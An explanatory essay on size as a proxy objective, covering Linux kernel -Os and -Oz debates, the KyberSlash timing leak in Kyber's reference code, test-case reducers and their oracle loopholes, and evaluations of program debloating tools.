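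Fedora had given up on -Os well before this. Jones (2012), in *[PATCH] Tell the world we gave up on pushing CC_OPTIMIZE_FOR_SIZE*, recalled that Fedora's developers kept finding workloads on which -Os performed terribly. He suggested keeping it for bulky parts of the kernel where speed mattered less, much as Torvalds had proposed the year before.

Ma (2012), in *[Suggestion] [x86]: Compiler Option Os is better on latest x86*, tested -Os on Intel's Sandy Bridge processors, which keep decoded instructions in a small extra cache. Ma reported that -Os raised instructions per cycle by 4.8% on a network benchmark and 2.7% on volano. But the -Os kernel executed 3% more instructions to complete volano and finished in almost exactly the same time, 269.4 seconds against 269.8. Instructions per cycle is a poor proxy for speed when one kernel needs more instructions for the same work. The tie is still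 much better for -Os than its 8% loss on volano in 2009. Processors, kernels and compilers had all changed in the meantime, so the two results don't show what caused the improvement.

### Clang builds and -Oz

A shorter version of the same episode occurred with Clang, which can also compile the kernel. Kaehlcke (2017), in *kbuild*, switched Clang builds from -Os to -Oz for anyone who had chosen the size option, giving smaller object code as the only reason. The change had originated with Behan Webster in 2014. When Dilek (2015) tried to submit a version, Webster objected that he was still studying its effects on other kinds of processor. Most of the 2017 discussion concerns who should get credit for the patch, and it includes no measurements of size or speed.

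In March 2019, a Clang build of the kernel failed because the linker could not find a library routine. Part of the kernel multiplies two 64-bit numbers and shifts the 128-bit result to the right, which takes only a few instructions. At -Oz, Clang instead called the routine to do the shift. Ordinary programs get it from a library supplied with the compiler, but the kernel does not include that library.

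Kaehlcke first proposed adding a copy of the routine to the kernel. Zijlstra (2019), in *[PATCH] lib*, objected that Clang did not call the routine even at -Os, which he called "Optimize for Sadness", and urged the others to drop -Oz. Kaehlcke (2019), in *Revert "kbuild*, restored -Os the same day, explaining that -Oz did not necessarily produce smaller images (finished kernels) and could harm performance. A library call can make one object file smaller while the routine it needs makes the image larger, which may be one reason object file size and image size diverged. Again, nobody posted any figures, so this episode is much weaker evidence of a slowdown than Molnar's test.

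Today the Linux kernel's configuration file makes -O2 the default, "for best performance and most helpful compile-time warnings". It offers -Os as the only alternative and does not include -Oz.

Optimising for size also made compiler warnings less useful. GCC gave so many false warnings at -Os that the kernel's build files switched some of them off. Developers often test with a configuration that turns on nearly every option. This used to include the size option, so they missed genuine warnings too. Bergmann changed the menu so that these test builds use -O2.

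### Poor proxy or poor compiler

All this could be due to GCC, since a better compiler might have produced code that was both small and fast. Torvalds still held to the cache argument in 2025, when he called instruction-cache misses "a very real thing" for the kernel and said that benchmarks often fail to show them.

The 20-byte copy supports this view, because rep movsl wasn't even the smallest choice. Five 1-byte movsl instructions take 5 bytes, while the version with a count takes 7. Vlasenko and Jelinek (2005), in *[Bug target/21329] [4.0 Regression] optimize i386 block copy*, had already changed how GCC made such choices at -Os. A user named vda.linux (2021), in *[Bug c/100320] New*, reported that the problem had returned on 32-bit processors, where repeating movsl was both shorter and more efficient for short copies.

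GCC also generates slow copying code when it hasn't been told to optimise for size. Guzik found that in ordinary kernel builds, GCC used rep instructions for fixed-size copies of more than 40 bytes. Replacing many of them with plain moves let one Intel server compile a tiny program 1.8% more times per second, and an AMD server just under 1% more. The kernel's code grew by 0.23%. Torvalds had rejected an earlier version of the patch, partly because he thought GCC's developers should fix the problem.

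Some of the faults would have remained even with a better compiler. Torvalds complained in March 2011 that -Os would put a multiplication in critical code because the equivalent shifts and additions were larger, even when the multiplication was far slower. GCC was correctly minimising size in this case. A compiler that always found the smallest code would replace rep movsl with five single moves, but it would keep the slow multiplication and probably find more ways to save space that slowed the code.

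A program that is smaller because it has less to do tends to be faster too, since the processor has fewer instructions to load and execute. But a compiler can also save bytes by replacing several quick instructions with a single slow one, which makes the program slower. A setting that optimises only for size allows both kinds of saving, so size breaks down as a proxy for speed. Defects in GCC made this problem worse.

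Optimising for size did not always make code slower, though. When Torvalds compared -Os with -O2 in 2005, -Os seemed to be faster. If Ma was right about newer processors, better fetching had since reduced the benefit of small code, while the slow instructions remained as slow as before. None of these measurements separates the effect of newer processors from that of changes in GCC.

Several kernel developers wanted a different objective. H. Peter Anvin imagined a setting called -Ok, for "kernel", which would be "a sane -Os", but somebody would have to decide which of GCC's size optimisations made sense. Such a setting would bring the compiler closer to what Torvalds had asked for in 2003, when he wrote that a good optimisation should minimise the sum of loading and execution time. Anvin was still wishing for -Ok in 2019, when Kaehlcke withdrew -Oz.

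## A size setting that opened a timing leak in encryption

One fault that Linux developers found in GCC's -Os, its use of slow division instructions, later turned out to be a security risk as well. In late 2023, researchers reported that the official code for Kyber, a new encryption method, divided secret numbers, so compiling it with -Os could make its running time depend on those numbers. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) recovered complete secret keys from such timings.

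Two computers use Kyber to agree on a shared key, which they can then use to encrypt their messages. One computer publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key. The other uses the public key to encrypt a random message that only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. Both then derive the shared key from that message. Kyber's designers built it to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's public-key encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology selected it in 2022 and has since standardised it as ML-KEM. Kyber comes in three strengths: Kyber512, Kyber768 and Kyber1024.

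### Constant-time code

Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess if the first letter is right. Someone who can measure the difference can find the letters one by one, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion, even though the program always gives the right answer.

Cryptographers therefore write constant-time code, which Pornin (2025) defines in *Constant-Time Code* as software whose timing reveals nothing about secret values, even statistically. Despite the name, the running time may vary, as long as the variation is unrelated to the secrets. The password program could meet this standard by comparing all eight letters every time.

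*Let's DOIT* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) lists three rules that programmers usually follow to prevent timing leaks. Code should never branch on a secret, never access a memory location that depends on one, and avoid using secrets in arithmetic whose duration depends on the numbers. Kyber's reference code, which many other programmers copied or adapted, followed the first two rules in its C source. But it divided secret numbers by 3,329, a constant used throughout Kyber, and many processors divide some numbers faster than others.

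### Two ways to divide by 3,329

The C source contains only a division sign, which leaves the method to the compiler. One option is the processor's division instruction. But because the divisor never changes, the compiler can also work out in advance that 2²⁸ ÷ 3,329 is about 80,636. The program then multiplies by 80,636 and shifts the result 28 binary places to the right, which divides it by 2²⁸ and drops the fraction. For 10,000, the two methods go as follows:

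- **Division:** 10,000 ÷ 3,329 = 3.0039, which rounds down to 3.
- **Multiplication and shift:** 10,000 × 80,636 = 806,360,000, and 806,360,000 ÷ 268,435,456 = 3.0039, which also rounds down to 3.

The second method gives the right answer for every whole number up to 150,000, but it gives wrong answers for some larger numbers because 80,636 is slightly too large. When Kyber decodes a message, it divides numbers between 1,664 and 8,320, well below that limit.

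Compilers usually multiply and shift instead of dividing because it is faster. On most processors, multiplying and shifting also take the same time whatever the numbers. Kudelski Security's *The KyberSlash vulnerability and the crystals-go library* (2024) therefore describes the replacement as good for both speed and security, and suggests that this is why nobody had spotted the problem earlier.

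GCC's -Os generally keeps the division instruction because it takes less space than the several instructions that would replace it. When Bernstein and colleagues compiled the decoding step for 64-bit x86 processors with GCC 14.1, the division instruction appeared at -Os but not at -O0, -O1, -O2 or -O3. A programmer who inspected the compiled code only at those four settings would have missed the leak.

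The timing differences are small. On the Cortex-M4, an Arm processor for embedded devices, dividing by 3,329 takes 3 clock cycles for numbers from 1 to 2,047 and 5 cycles for numbers from 2,048 to 32,767. On the Raspberry Pi 2, a small, cheap computer, GCC by default compiles for processors that may lack a division instruction, so at -Os it called a software routine. That routine took 20 cycles longer when the number being divided was 3,329 or more. Kyber's secret numbers can fall on either side of these thresholds.

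### The recovered keys

The reference code divided secret numbers at two points. The first leak, KyberSlash1, was in the step that turns decrypted numbers into the bits of a message. The second, KyberSlash2, was in the compression of ciphertexts, or encrypted messages. After decrypting a message, the recipient encrypts it again to check that the ciphertext was valid. The result of this second encryption can reveal information about the secret key, so it needs protection even though ciphertexts are normally sent in public.

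Bernstein and colleagues tested whether someone who could submit ciphertexts and time their decryption could work out the key.

| Processor | Kyber variant | Leak | Keys recovered | Time per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A7 (Raspberry Pi 2) | Kyber512 | KyberSlash1 | 10 of 10 | 2 to 4 hours |
| Cortex-M4, timing itself | Kyber768 | KyberSlash2 | 10 of 10 | About 4 minutes |
| Cortex-M4, timed by a second device | Kyber768 | KyberSlash2 | 10 of 10 | About 20 minutes |
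| Cortex-A55 (a smartphone processor) | Kyber768 | KyberSlash2 | 1 of 1 | Not given |

A timing difference of a few cycles was enough to expose a whole key, but the conditions favoured the attacker. On the Raspberry Pi, the program that took the measurements ran on the same processor as Kyber. The second device in the Cortex-M4 trial ran no code on its target, but a cable connected the two, so that trial is weak evidence about attacks over a busy network. On the Cortex-A55, the timings were so noisy that recovering one key took about 37 million decryptions, compared with 24,576 in the Cortex-M4 trial.

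Kyber's maintainers removed the first division on 1 December 2023 and the second on 30 December. At least twelve other libraries adopted fixes, including Amazon's AWS-LC and Cloudflare's CIRCL. Bernstein and colleagues did not investigate whether those libraries had been exploitable.

Some versions of Kyber had never contained the divisions of secret values. The official version for AVX2, a set of processor instructions that handle several values at once, already used multiplication instead. Bernstein (2023), in *variable-time Kyber ref software*, attributes this to efforts to make the code faster and notes that rewriting code for such instructions often also removes variations in timing.

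### Correct results and unspecified timing

GCC followed the rules of C, which define the result of a division but not how long it may take. The compiler therefore has to preserve a program's results but not its timing. Kyber decrypts the same messages and derives the same shared keys whether it is compiled with -Os or -O2, so a test that compares only these results can't detect the leak.

Pornin makes the same point about a case where Clang turned constant-time code into a branch that depended on a secret. "This is not a compiler defect," he writes, because compilers are supposed to find such shortcuts. Few programs handle secrets, and in the rest a shortcut that depends on the data simply saves time.

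Someone who built Kyber with -Os to fit it on a small device chose to give up speed for size, but she had no reason to think she was also giving up the secrecy of her key. She could measure the lost speed by timing the program, but the leak is harder to discover because the program works normally until somebody else uses the key.

Cryptographers already knew of the general danger. Bernstein and colleagues point out that Paul Kocher's 1996 paper, which made timing attacks widely known, listed division instructions and compiler optimisations among the possible causes.

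### Leaks at speed settings

Banning -Os would not have been enough to protect Kyber, because GCC 14.1 produces division instructions for 32-bit MIPS processors even when it optimises for speed.

*Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) reported another leak, from Clang. During both encryption and decryption, Kyber turns each 0 bit of the secret message into the number 0 and each 1 bit into 1,665. The reference code did this without branching on the bit. It expanded the bit into a mask of all zeros or all ones and combined the mask with 1,665. A mask of zeros gives 0 and a mask of ones leaves 1,665 unchanged, so the code performs the same steps for either bit.

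Clang versions 15 to 18 turned this back into a branch on x86 processors. PQShield, the company where Purnal worked, compiled a simplified safe version and an unsafe one at -Os, and the main loop came out the same in both. The branch also appeared at -O1, and at -O2 and -O3 with vectorisation turned off. With vectorisation on, -O2 and -O3 produced both branching code and vectorised code without the branch, and the processor seemed to run the vectorised code. Purnal recovered an ML-KEM-512 key from the branching version in about ten minutes on his laptop.

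Dankbaar (2024), in *The disappearance of constant-time execution*, compiled a large set of cryptographic routines with seven releases of Clang, from version 15 to version 18. Depending on the release, between 18 and 26 tests failed at -O3, compared with 2 to 4 at -Os and none without optimisation. Failures tended to be more common with newer releases.

By this count, optimising for speed broke constant-time code more often than optimising for size. However, the tool Dankbaar used checked only for branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets, not for divisions, so it would have missed KyberSlash. Neither objective measures whether timing depends on a secret, and which one causes more leaks varies with the code, the compiler and the processor.

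### Rewriting the source

To fix KyberSlash, Kyber's maintainers wrote the multiplication and shift directly into the source code. The corrected decoding step multiplies by 80,635, which is 2²⁸ ÷ 3,329 rounded down. To compensate for the rounding, it first adds 1,665 to the number instead of the 1,664 used in the old code. In reply to Bernstein's report, Peter Schwabe of the Kyber team acknowledged that a very smart compiler could still turn this back into a division, though he thought it much less likely.

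The fix for the leak Purnal found moved the choice between 0 and 1,665 into a separate file, so that Clang could no longer detect that the mask had only two possible values. Bernstein asked whether link-time optimisation, which works across files, would defeat this fix. He preferred to combine the secret with a variable that always holds zero but that the compiler must assume could change.

Pornin calls hiding the purpose of code from the compiler "a fool's errand". A trick that worked around 2015 no longer works with Clang 18, and he expects later compilers to defeat today's tricks too. Programmers can bypass the compiler by writing processor instructions directly, but he thinks this will eventually fail as well, because processors increasingly rewrite instructions as they run them.

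Compiler developers could instead require the compiler to preserve timing. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a proposed command that chooses between two values without a branch, which every optimisation pass would have to leave intact. This command would suit the code in Purnal's case but not the divisions behind KyberSlash, because constant-time arithmetic is only planned. Arsenault, in *[ConstantTime][Clang] Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, was still reviewing the proposal in May 2026.

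### Checking the compiled program

Because the compiler can introduce a leak, it makes sense to check the compiled program. The tool Valgrind runs a compiled program and warns when its behaviour depends on memory that the program never set. If testers mark secrets as unset memory, Valgrind shows where the secrets affect branches or memory addresses. Bernstein and colleagues adapted Valgrind to warn about divisions too, and their version detected all the divisions behind KyberSlash.

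They then applied it to SUPERCOP, a large collection of cryptographic software. The scan covered 1,283 implementations intended to avoid secret-dependent branches and memory addresses, plus four implementations of New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber. It took 87 minutes on a machine with 128 processor cores. All the divisions involving secret data that it found were in New Hope when compiled with GCC at -Os. Clang's -Os did not produce them, though LLVM may keep division instructions at -Oz.

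A second run included many more methods for agreeing on keys. It flagged 556 lines of code in 139 implementations, but Bernstein and colleagues did not analyse them all, and a flagged line is not necessarily exploitable.

A scan can also miss leaks, because it checks only the compiled versions it is given and the parts of the program that run. Another compiler release or option may produce a division that the tested version did not contain. Such checks are still useful. RustSec, a database of security flaws in Rust software, reports that an analysis of compiled code found a similar division in a library for ML-DSA, a method for signing digital documents.

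### Formal verification

The researchers who first noticed KyberSlash were trying to prove that their Rust version of Kyber did not leak secrets through its timing. They translated it into F*, a language for writing proofs about programs, and labelled every number as public or secret. Their rules allowed division only for public numbers, so the automatic checker rejected the line that divided a secret number.

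The checker initially missed KyberSlash2 because the researchers had labelled all ciphertexts as public, including those that the recipient recomputes during decryption. Once they corrected the label, it flagged that division too. A proof can rule out a whole class of leaks only if people correctly identify what is secret.

Bernstein and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof applies to the source code, so a compiler could still add a leak. Other researchers have extended the guarantee to compilation. Dankbaar describes a modified version of CompCert, a C compiler mathematically proven correct. The modified version provably keeps constant-time code constant-time, even after optimisation.

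*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) assumes that division always reveals the numbers involved. A program that divides a secret therefore fails the proof, even if a particular compiler would have used multiplication instead. The corrected source can pass, and the compiler can still choose the shorter instruction for the remaining divisions because they involve only public numbers.

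## Shrinking programs with only tests as a limit

A compiler has to preserve what a program does, even at -Oz. Some other tools that shrink programs only have to satisfy a test oracle, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each candidate. They delete code and keep each deletion if the result passes, so they can remove anything the oracle doesn't check for.

Programmers use these tools for two different jobs, though much the same loop can do both. A test-case reducer shrinks a program that triggers a bug in other software, such as a compiler, so that developers can see what causes the bug. A debloater shrinks a program that people will go on using, by removing features they don't need.

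### How C-Reduce works

John Regehr, a computer scientist, and his colleagues were finding bugs in C compilers by giving them randomly generated programs. In *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) report that this worked best when the programs averaged 81 kilobytes, far more than a compiler developer wants to read. Regehr had to cut them down before he could report the bugs, and he soon tired of doing it by hand. The result was C-Reduce, which Regehr describes in *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)*. It works roughly as follows:

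1. Copy the current program and make one change to the copy, such as deleting a function or a few lines.
2. Run the oracle on the changed copy.
3. If the oracle accepts the copy, make it the current program. Otherwise discard it and try the next change.
4. After trying every kind of change, start again. Stop when a whole round leaves the program no smaller.

The person reporting the bug supplies the oracle, usually a short script. For a compiler that crashes, the script might run the compiler and look for a particular error message. C-Reduce has no information about the bug. It has 110 passes, each making one kind of change, and it starts with those likely to shorten the program most. A few can temporarily make the program longer, because this sometimes makes larger cuts possible.

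Regehr and colleagues tried their reducers on 98 programs of 37 to 297 kilobytes, and the best result for each was typically under half a kilobyte. That result may not be the smallest possible program, because the search stops once none of its changes helps.

Shrinking removes almost everything in the original program, including whatever it was meant to do. This loss is acceptable because the program is now needed only to show the bug. Small size is close to what the developers want, so most problems come from the oracle, the test that checks whether the bug is still present.

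### Loopholes in the oracle

Regehr and colleagues give the example of a program that creates a variable x, sets it to 2 and returns x + 1. Code from a correct compiler returns 3, while code from a faulty one returns something else. If the oracle checks only whether the two results differ, C-Reduce may delete the line that sets x to 2.

The shorter program reads a variable that has no value yet. This is undefined behaviour, for which the C standard sets no requirements, so two correct compilers may produce different results. GCC and Clang did so on a common Linux system. The oracle still accepts the program, even though the program no longer demonstrates a compiler bug. Every later candidate starts from this version, so the search is likely to keep producing programs that don't demonstrate one.

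The 1999 C standard describes 190 more kinds of undefined behaviour. In Regehr's experience, C-Reduce will almost certainly introduce some unless the oracle rules it out. No single tool detects every kind, so people combine several. Regehr's full oracle for a miscompiled program makes seven checks. The first two check that the C standard fully defines the program and that the program doesn't depend on choices the standard leaves to the compiler. The next four check that both compilers can build the program and that both versions finish in time. Only the last checks whether the results differ in a way that reveals a fault.

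A badly written oracle can even accept an empty file. Suppose it checks whether the faulty compiler fails to produce a program that returns 3. An empty file passes, because the compiler produces no program from it. In *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools*, Tratt (2026) uses Shrink Ray, a reducer that checks for oracles that accept empty input. He triggers this check "worryingly often". When he compares two versions of a program, he therefore requires one to give the correct answer and the other to give a different answer.

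In the Linux kernel, the proxy was the objective, since developers minimised size when they wanted speed. Here the proxy is in the constraint, which uses a difference between two results as a stand-in for a compiler bug. The search for shorter programs finds ones whose results differ without a compiler bug.

### One bug replaced by another

Suppose a compiler crashes on a 3,000-line program because of a subtle fault in how it handles loops, and the oracle checks only whether the compiler crashes. After a few hundred deletions, C-Reduce tries a version with a malformed declaration, which crashes the compiler for a trivial and unrelated reason. The oracle accepts it. From then on, C-Reduce is shrinking a program that triggers the trivial bug, and the developers may never learn about the loop fault.

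A test-case reducer can start with a program that triggers one bug and end with a smaller program that triggers a different one. MacIver (2019) calls this slippage in *Notes on Test-Case Reduction*. In *Reducers are Fuzzers*, Regehr writes that it happens all the time with segmentation faults (crashes caused by improper memory access) because one looks much like another.

How often slippage happens seems to depend on the reducer. In *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, Holmes, Groce and Alipour reduced 113 tests that exposed faults in Mozilla's JavaScript engine. A simple reducer that removed lines slipped to a different fault in three of them, or 2.7%. Earlier work with tests from the same generator had estimated 23%. Holmes and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier reducer, which was far more aggressive and could also delete single characters and simplify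 expressions. They didn't run both reducers on the same 113 tests, but the explanation is plausible because a reducer that can make more kinds of change has more ways to reach another bug.

A narrower oracle helps, such as the one in MacIver's tool, Hypothesis, which accepts a smaller test only if it produces the same type of error from the same line of code. Holmes and colleagues produced several reduced tests from each original. One of their methods removes parts of the first reduced test from the original and then reduces what is left, so that the same result can't recur. In a small program with two planted faults, this method raised the average number of faults found per test from 1.05 to 1.14 but took nearly seven times as long. It recovered none of the three lost faults in the JavaScript engine.

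Slippage can also help people find bugs. Regehr took a C++ program that prints "Hello World!++", including 550 kilobytes of library code, and had C-Reduce shrink it while keeping it printing "Hello". There was no bug to preserve, but in about 24 hours the candidates set off six different internal errors in GCC's C++ compiler, four of which appeared to be new.

### Removing features people do not use

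The standard version of tar, a program that packs files into an archive, has 97 command-line options. BusyBox, a collection of small utilities for devices with little memory, includes a version with eight. The full tar had a security flaw in code that many people never need. BusyBox's developers made their smaller version by hand, whereas a debloater is supposed to shrink a program automatically.

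*Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents a debloater called Chisel. The user writes a test script that requires the reduced program to compile, give the right results for the features the user wants, and not crash when someone tries the others. Chisel then deletes code in a loop much like C-Reduce's.

Most deletions break something, so an unguided search wastes most of its trials. Chisel uses reinforcement learning to choose better candidates based on the results of its earlier trials. It records which parts of the program each candidate kept and whether that candidate passed the tests. It uses these records to build a model that predicts which untested candidates are likely to pass, and tries those first. On mkdir, which creates directories, this cut the number of trials from 5,169 to 1,174. The learning affects only the order of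 the search, so the test script still determines what Chisel may remove.

Across ten common programs, Chisel removed 89% of the statements that could run. It cut rm, which deletes files, from 3,470 statements to 73, fewer than the 89 in BusyBox's version. In six of the ten programs, the cuts also removed a known security flaw.

Chisel's developers guarantee on its website that removing any single remaining statement would make the program fail its specification. This means that Chisel removes any statement that no test depends on. They also say that the reduced program is correct with respect to the specification "and is therefore robust", but that would follow only if the specification covered everything that could go wrong.

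The text-search program grep keeps a table of symbols and enlarges it when it fills up. Heo and colleagues found that their tool Chisel had deleted the code that enlarges the table, and the tests still passed. They then ran a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many unusual inputs, and added the inputs that caused crashes to the test script. When Chisel ran again, it kept the code. They report that up to three such rounds are typically enough, but acknowledge that the result may be incomplete.

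Later tests were much less encouraging. In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) tried ten tools on 20 programs. More than a third of the debloated programs could not carry out the functions they were supposed to keep. The researchers tested the 90 that passed this check for up to 12 more hours, comparing each with its original on inputs for both kept and removed features. Of these, 25 crashed or produced errors, and another 39 still contained features that the tool should have removed. Only 26, or 13% of all attempts, passed these tests too.

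The 13% success rate counts both broken programs and programs with leftover features as failures, though the latter may work perfectly well. But 20 of the 26 successes came from tools that remove only library code the program never calls. Attempts to remove features that some users might want succeeded six times in 180, and one of those successes was Chisel's. Chisel also left five of the larger programs unchanged, which counted as processing them successfully because the original programs already passed its tests.

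### Programs reduced by hand

Brown and colleagues still had to judge programs by running them, so they could miss anything their inputs didn't trigger. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) instead worked out by hand which code each program needed.

The researchers took 11 programs, including mkdir, rm, sort and the web server nginx, and chose one feature of each to keep. For mkdir, it was creating a directory with given permissions. They first removed the code for all other options, then went through the remaining functions block by block. They kept a line if it contributed to the chosen feature, handled an important error or made the feature more efficient. Two of the researchers reduced each program independently. Their agreement averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

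The researchers then defined two error rates:

- **False removal** is the share of needed code that a tool deleted.
- **False retention** is the share of unneeded code that it kept.

Suppose a program has 600 needed lines and 400 unneeded ones, and a debloater keeps 180 of the needed lines and 40 of the unneeded ones. Its false removal rate is 70%, because it removed 420 of the 600 needed lines, and its false retention rate is 10%, because it kept 40 of the 400 unneeded lines. Leaving the program unchanged would give a false removal rate of 0% and a false retention rate of 100%, and deleting every line would reverse those rates.

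Bilal and colleagues tested eight debloaters. One, Razor, edits compiled machine code. They could not reliably match that code to their hand-reduced versions, so they only inspected Razor's results. The averages for the other seven were as follows.

| Tool | How it selects code to keep | Unit | False removal | False retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Deletes code and runs tests | Lines | 71% | 9% |
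| Chisel | Deletes code and runs tests | Lines | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | Keeps code that ran during tests | Lines | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | As Cov, plus related code | Lines | 29% | 57% |
| Lmcas | Analyses code without tests | Functions | 5% | 85% |
| Trimmer | Analyses code without tests | Functions | 6% | 66% |
| Occam | Analyses code without tests | Functions | 0% | 80% |

Blade and Chisel removed nearly all the unneeded code, but they also removed almost three-quarters of the needed code. The worst case was Blade on sed, which edits text by following a script. Blade deleted 94% of the lines that the researchers had kept, leaving about 1,150 of 19,150. The researchers had kept 92% of the program because sed still had to run scripts from a file, and such scripts can use almost any of its features. The handful of test scripts presumably used far less of the code.

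These figures depend partly on what the researchers counted as needed. They counted important error handling as needed, so a tool that removes it scores badly even if the program works in normal use. The effects of the missing code are therefore more informative than the percentages alone.

### Error handlers, locks and a directory guard

If the operating system can't create a directory, perhaps because the disk is full, mkdir normally prints a message that names the directory. None of the tests caused this failure, so the code that reports it never ran, and Cov removed it. Someone using the reduced program could believe that a directory existed when it did not.

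The program uniq, which removes repeated lines, normally stops if the user gives it too many file names. Blade, Chisel and Razor all removed the check that does this, so the program could run code never meant for such input and loop forever.

The second loss affects programs that do several things at once. To sort a large file, `sort` divides the work among parallel threads that take tasks from a shared queue. Before a thread adds a task, it locks the queue so that no other thread can change it at the same time. Without the lock, two threads may write to the same place and lose a task. Blade removed the lock and the signal that wakes a waiting thread.

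The tests still passed because threads seldom collide. If a collision happens in one run in 10,000, a suite that runs sort 100 times will miss the fault 99% of the time. On a server that sorts 100,000 files a day, the collision would happen about ten times a day.

The third loss happened while Blade was still working on rm. Every directory on a Unix-like system contains two special entries, "." for the directory itself and ".." for the one above it. When rm deletes a directory and its contents, it has to skip both entries. Otherwise it may move up into the parent directory and delete files elsewhere on the system.

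Blade removed the code that skips them, compiled the result and ran the tests to check whether the deletion was acceptable. The altered rm deleted /bin, which holds many of the system's basic commands. Blade was running in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, so the damage stayed inside it, but the process crashed before finishing.

The test did expose this fault, but only through the damage the fault caused, so Bilal and colleagues are not quite right to present it as one that practical test suites are unlikely to catch. An oracle that runs every candidate is safe only if no candidate can harm the host machine.

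### Whether better tests would help

One could object that the tests were poor, and for uniq that is true. One more test, with an extra file name, would have protected the code. Bilal and colleagues combined the relevant tests from earlier debloating studies, but those tests were not written to cover every failure.

They argue that mkdir is different because no user input can trigger the missing message, which depends on the state of the machine. Existing test suites vary what the user types but keep the environment fixed, so more tests of the same kind would never reach the code. To protect it, a tester would have to use up the disk's capacity for new files or simulate a hardware fault, and no existing suite does either.

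This is a strong argument against ordinary tests, but it doesn't rule out all tests. A tester could replace the operating system's directory function with one that always fails, then check that mkdir prints the right message. But covering every failure this way would take many tests, because a program may use dozens of operating system services, each of which can fail in several ways, and somebody has to specify the right response to each failure. Anyone who could list those responses would nearly have a list of the code to keep, and could instead prevent the tool from changing that code.

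Fuzzing saves some of this work, as it did with grep. But random input doesn't fill a disk, and a fuzzer that only detects crashes won't catch a missing message. Locks are even harder to test, because the same test can give different results on different runs.

The search also makes gaps in the tests more harmful than in ordinary software development. A programmer who changes one line of sort is unlikely to touch the lock by accident, and would probably recognise it. Chisel and Blade try deletions throughout the program and keep those that pass, so they tend to delete whatever the tests don't protect.

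### Keeping code unless it is provably unneeded

Lmcas, Trimmer and Occam instead have the user state how the program will run, for instance that mkdir will never receive the option for creating nested directories. The tool fixes that setting as "off" and deletes code that could run only if it were on. The error message stays because nothing in the program guarantees that calls to the operating system will succeed. The lock in sort also stays.

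These tools removed almost no needed functions, except from `date`, where Lmcas deleted 48% of them and Trimmer 37%. But they left most of the bloat. On several programs, Lmcas kept every function that the researchers had removed. Their scores aren't directly comparable with Chisel's, because a function counts as kept even if some of its lines are gone. Bilal and colleagues also inspected the code and found that the static tools generally avoided the failures they had seen elsewhere. In tests by Brown and colleagues, however, Trimmer and Occam both produced some faulty programs, and many of the working ones took 28% to 76% longer to run.

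CovA is designed to combine the two approaches by keeping code related to whatever ran during the tests. It deleted far fewer needed lines than Chisel, but keeping part of a feature can do more harm than removing all of it. When CovA reduced gzip to a version for decompressing files, it left in part of the compression code. If someone uses this version to compress a file, it deletes the original without writing a compressed copy.

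Bilal and colleagues also combine the two error rates into one score, F1, which weights them equally. Cov has the highest F1 of the four tools that edit source code, at 55% against 52% for CovA, although it deletes nearly twice as much needed code as CovA. Most users would surely weigh the errors differently, because removing a needed lock introduces a new fault, while keeping unneeded code leaves the program roughly as it was.

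*Program Debloating via Multi-Granularity Stochastic Optimization*, by Tang, Gong and colleagues, describes Mop, a tool that lets users choose how much functionality to give up for a smaller program. Mop maximises a weighted sum of the code removed and the share of sample inputs that the program still handles. On average, it removed nearly 70% of the code and kept 58% of the inputs working. Users can also list inputs that must keep working whatever the weights. The sum doesn't include error handling, so Tang and colleagues run a fuzzer afterwards and put back code that prevents the crashes and hangs it finds.

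### Reducing for more than length

Even in test-case reduction, the shortest result isn't always the best. Regehr and colleagues point out that removing spaces and line breaks makes almost any C program smaller but harder to read. Replacing one kind of data structure with a simpler one can make a program much easier to understand while adding only one byte.

Tratt describes an input's length as a proxy for how well it helps him find the bug. The system he works on records the instructions a program executes, and he has to read this record, called a trace, when something goes wrong. A short program can still produce a long trace. In one case, ordinary reduction left him with traces of 40,000 lines, too many to make sense of.

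Shrink Ray has no setting for trace length, so Tratt put the requirement in the oracle. His script stores the shortest trace so far and rejects any candidate with a longer one. Shrink Ray still tries to shorten the input, but it can no longer do so by lengthening the trace. The final input was slightly larger than before, and its traces fell to 10,100 lines. Tratt found the bug within half an hour.

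Tratt uses a similar method for bugs that appear only in some runs. If an error occurs a third of the time, an oracle that accepts one error in three runs may let the error become rarer as the input shrinks. Requiring an error in all three runs would prevent most of this, but the original input would then pass only about 4% of the time, and the reduction could hardly begin. He starts with the lenient oracle and switches to the strict one when a smaller input happens to produce the error more reliably.

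## Learned compilers and their stand-ins for size

LLVM's -Oz setting starts from the same list of passes, in the same order, for every program, although the best order varies between programs. In the temperature-conversion example, inlining the function allowed the compiler to delete the code for unused units. If the pass that deletes code runs only before the inlining, the compiler cannot yet determine which unit the call uses, so the code stays. Compiler researchers call the choice of passes and their order the pass-ordering problem.

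There are too many possible pass orders to try them all. Jain and colleagues calculate that the 54 different passes in LLVM 10's -Oz can fill its 90 steps in 54⁹⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁵⁶. Liang, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Compiler Pass Orders using Coreset and Normalized Value Prediction*, considered sequences of only 45 steps, but with 124 passes to choose from, there are still about 10⁹⁴ of them. However, a good sequence often suits many programs. Liang and colleagues found 50 sequences that beat -Oz by an average of 5.8% when they used the best of the 50 for each program.

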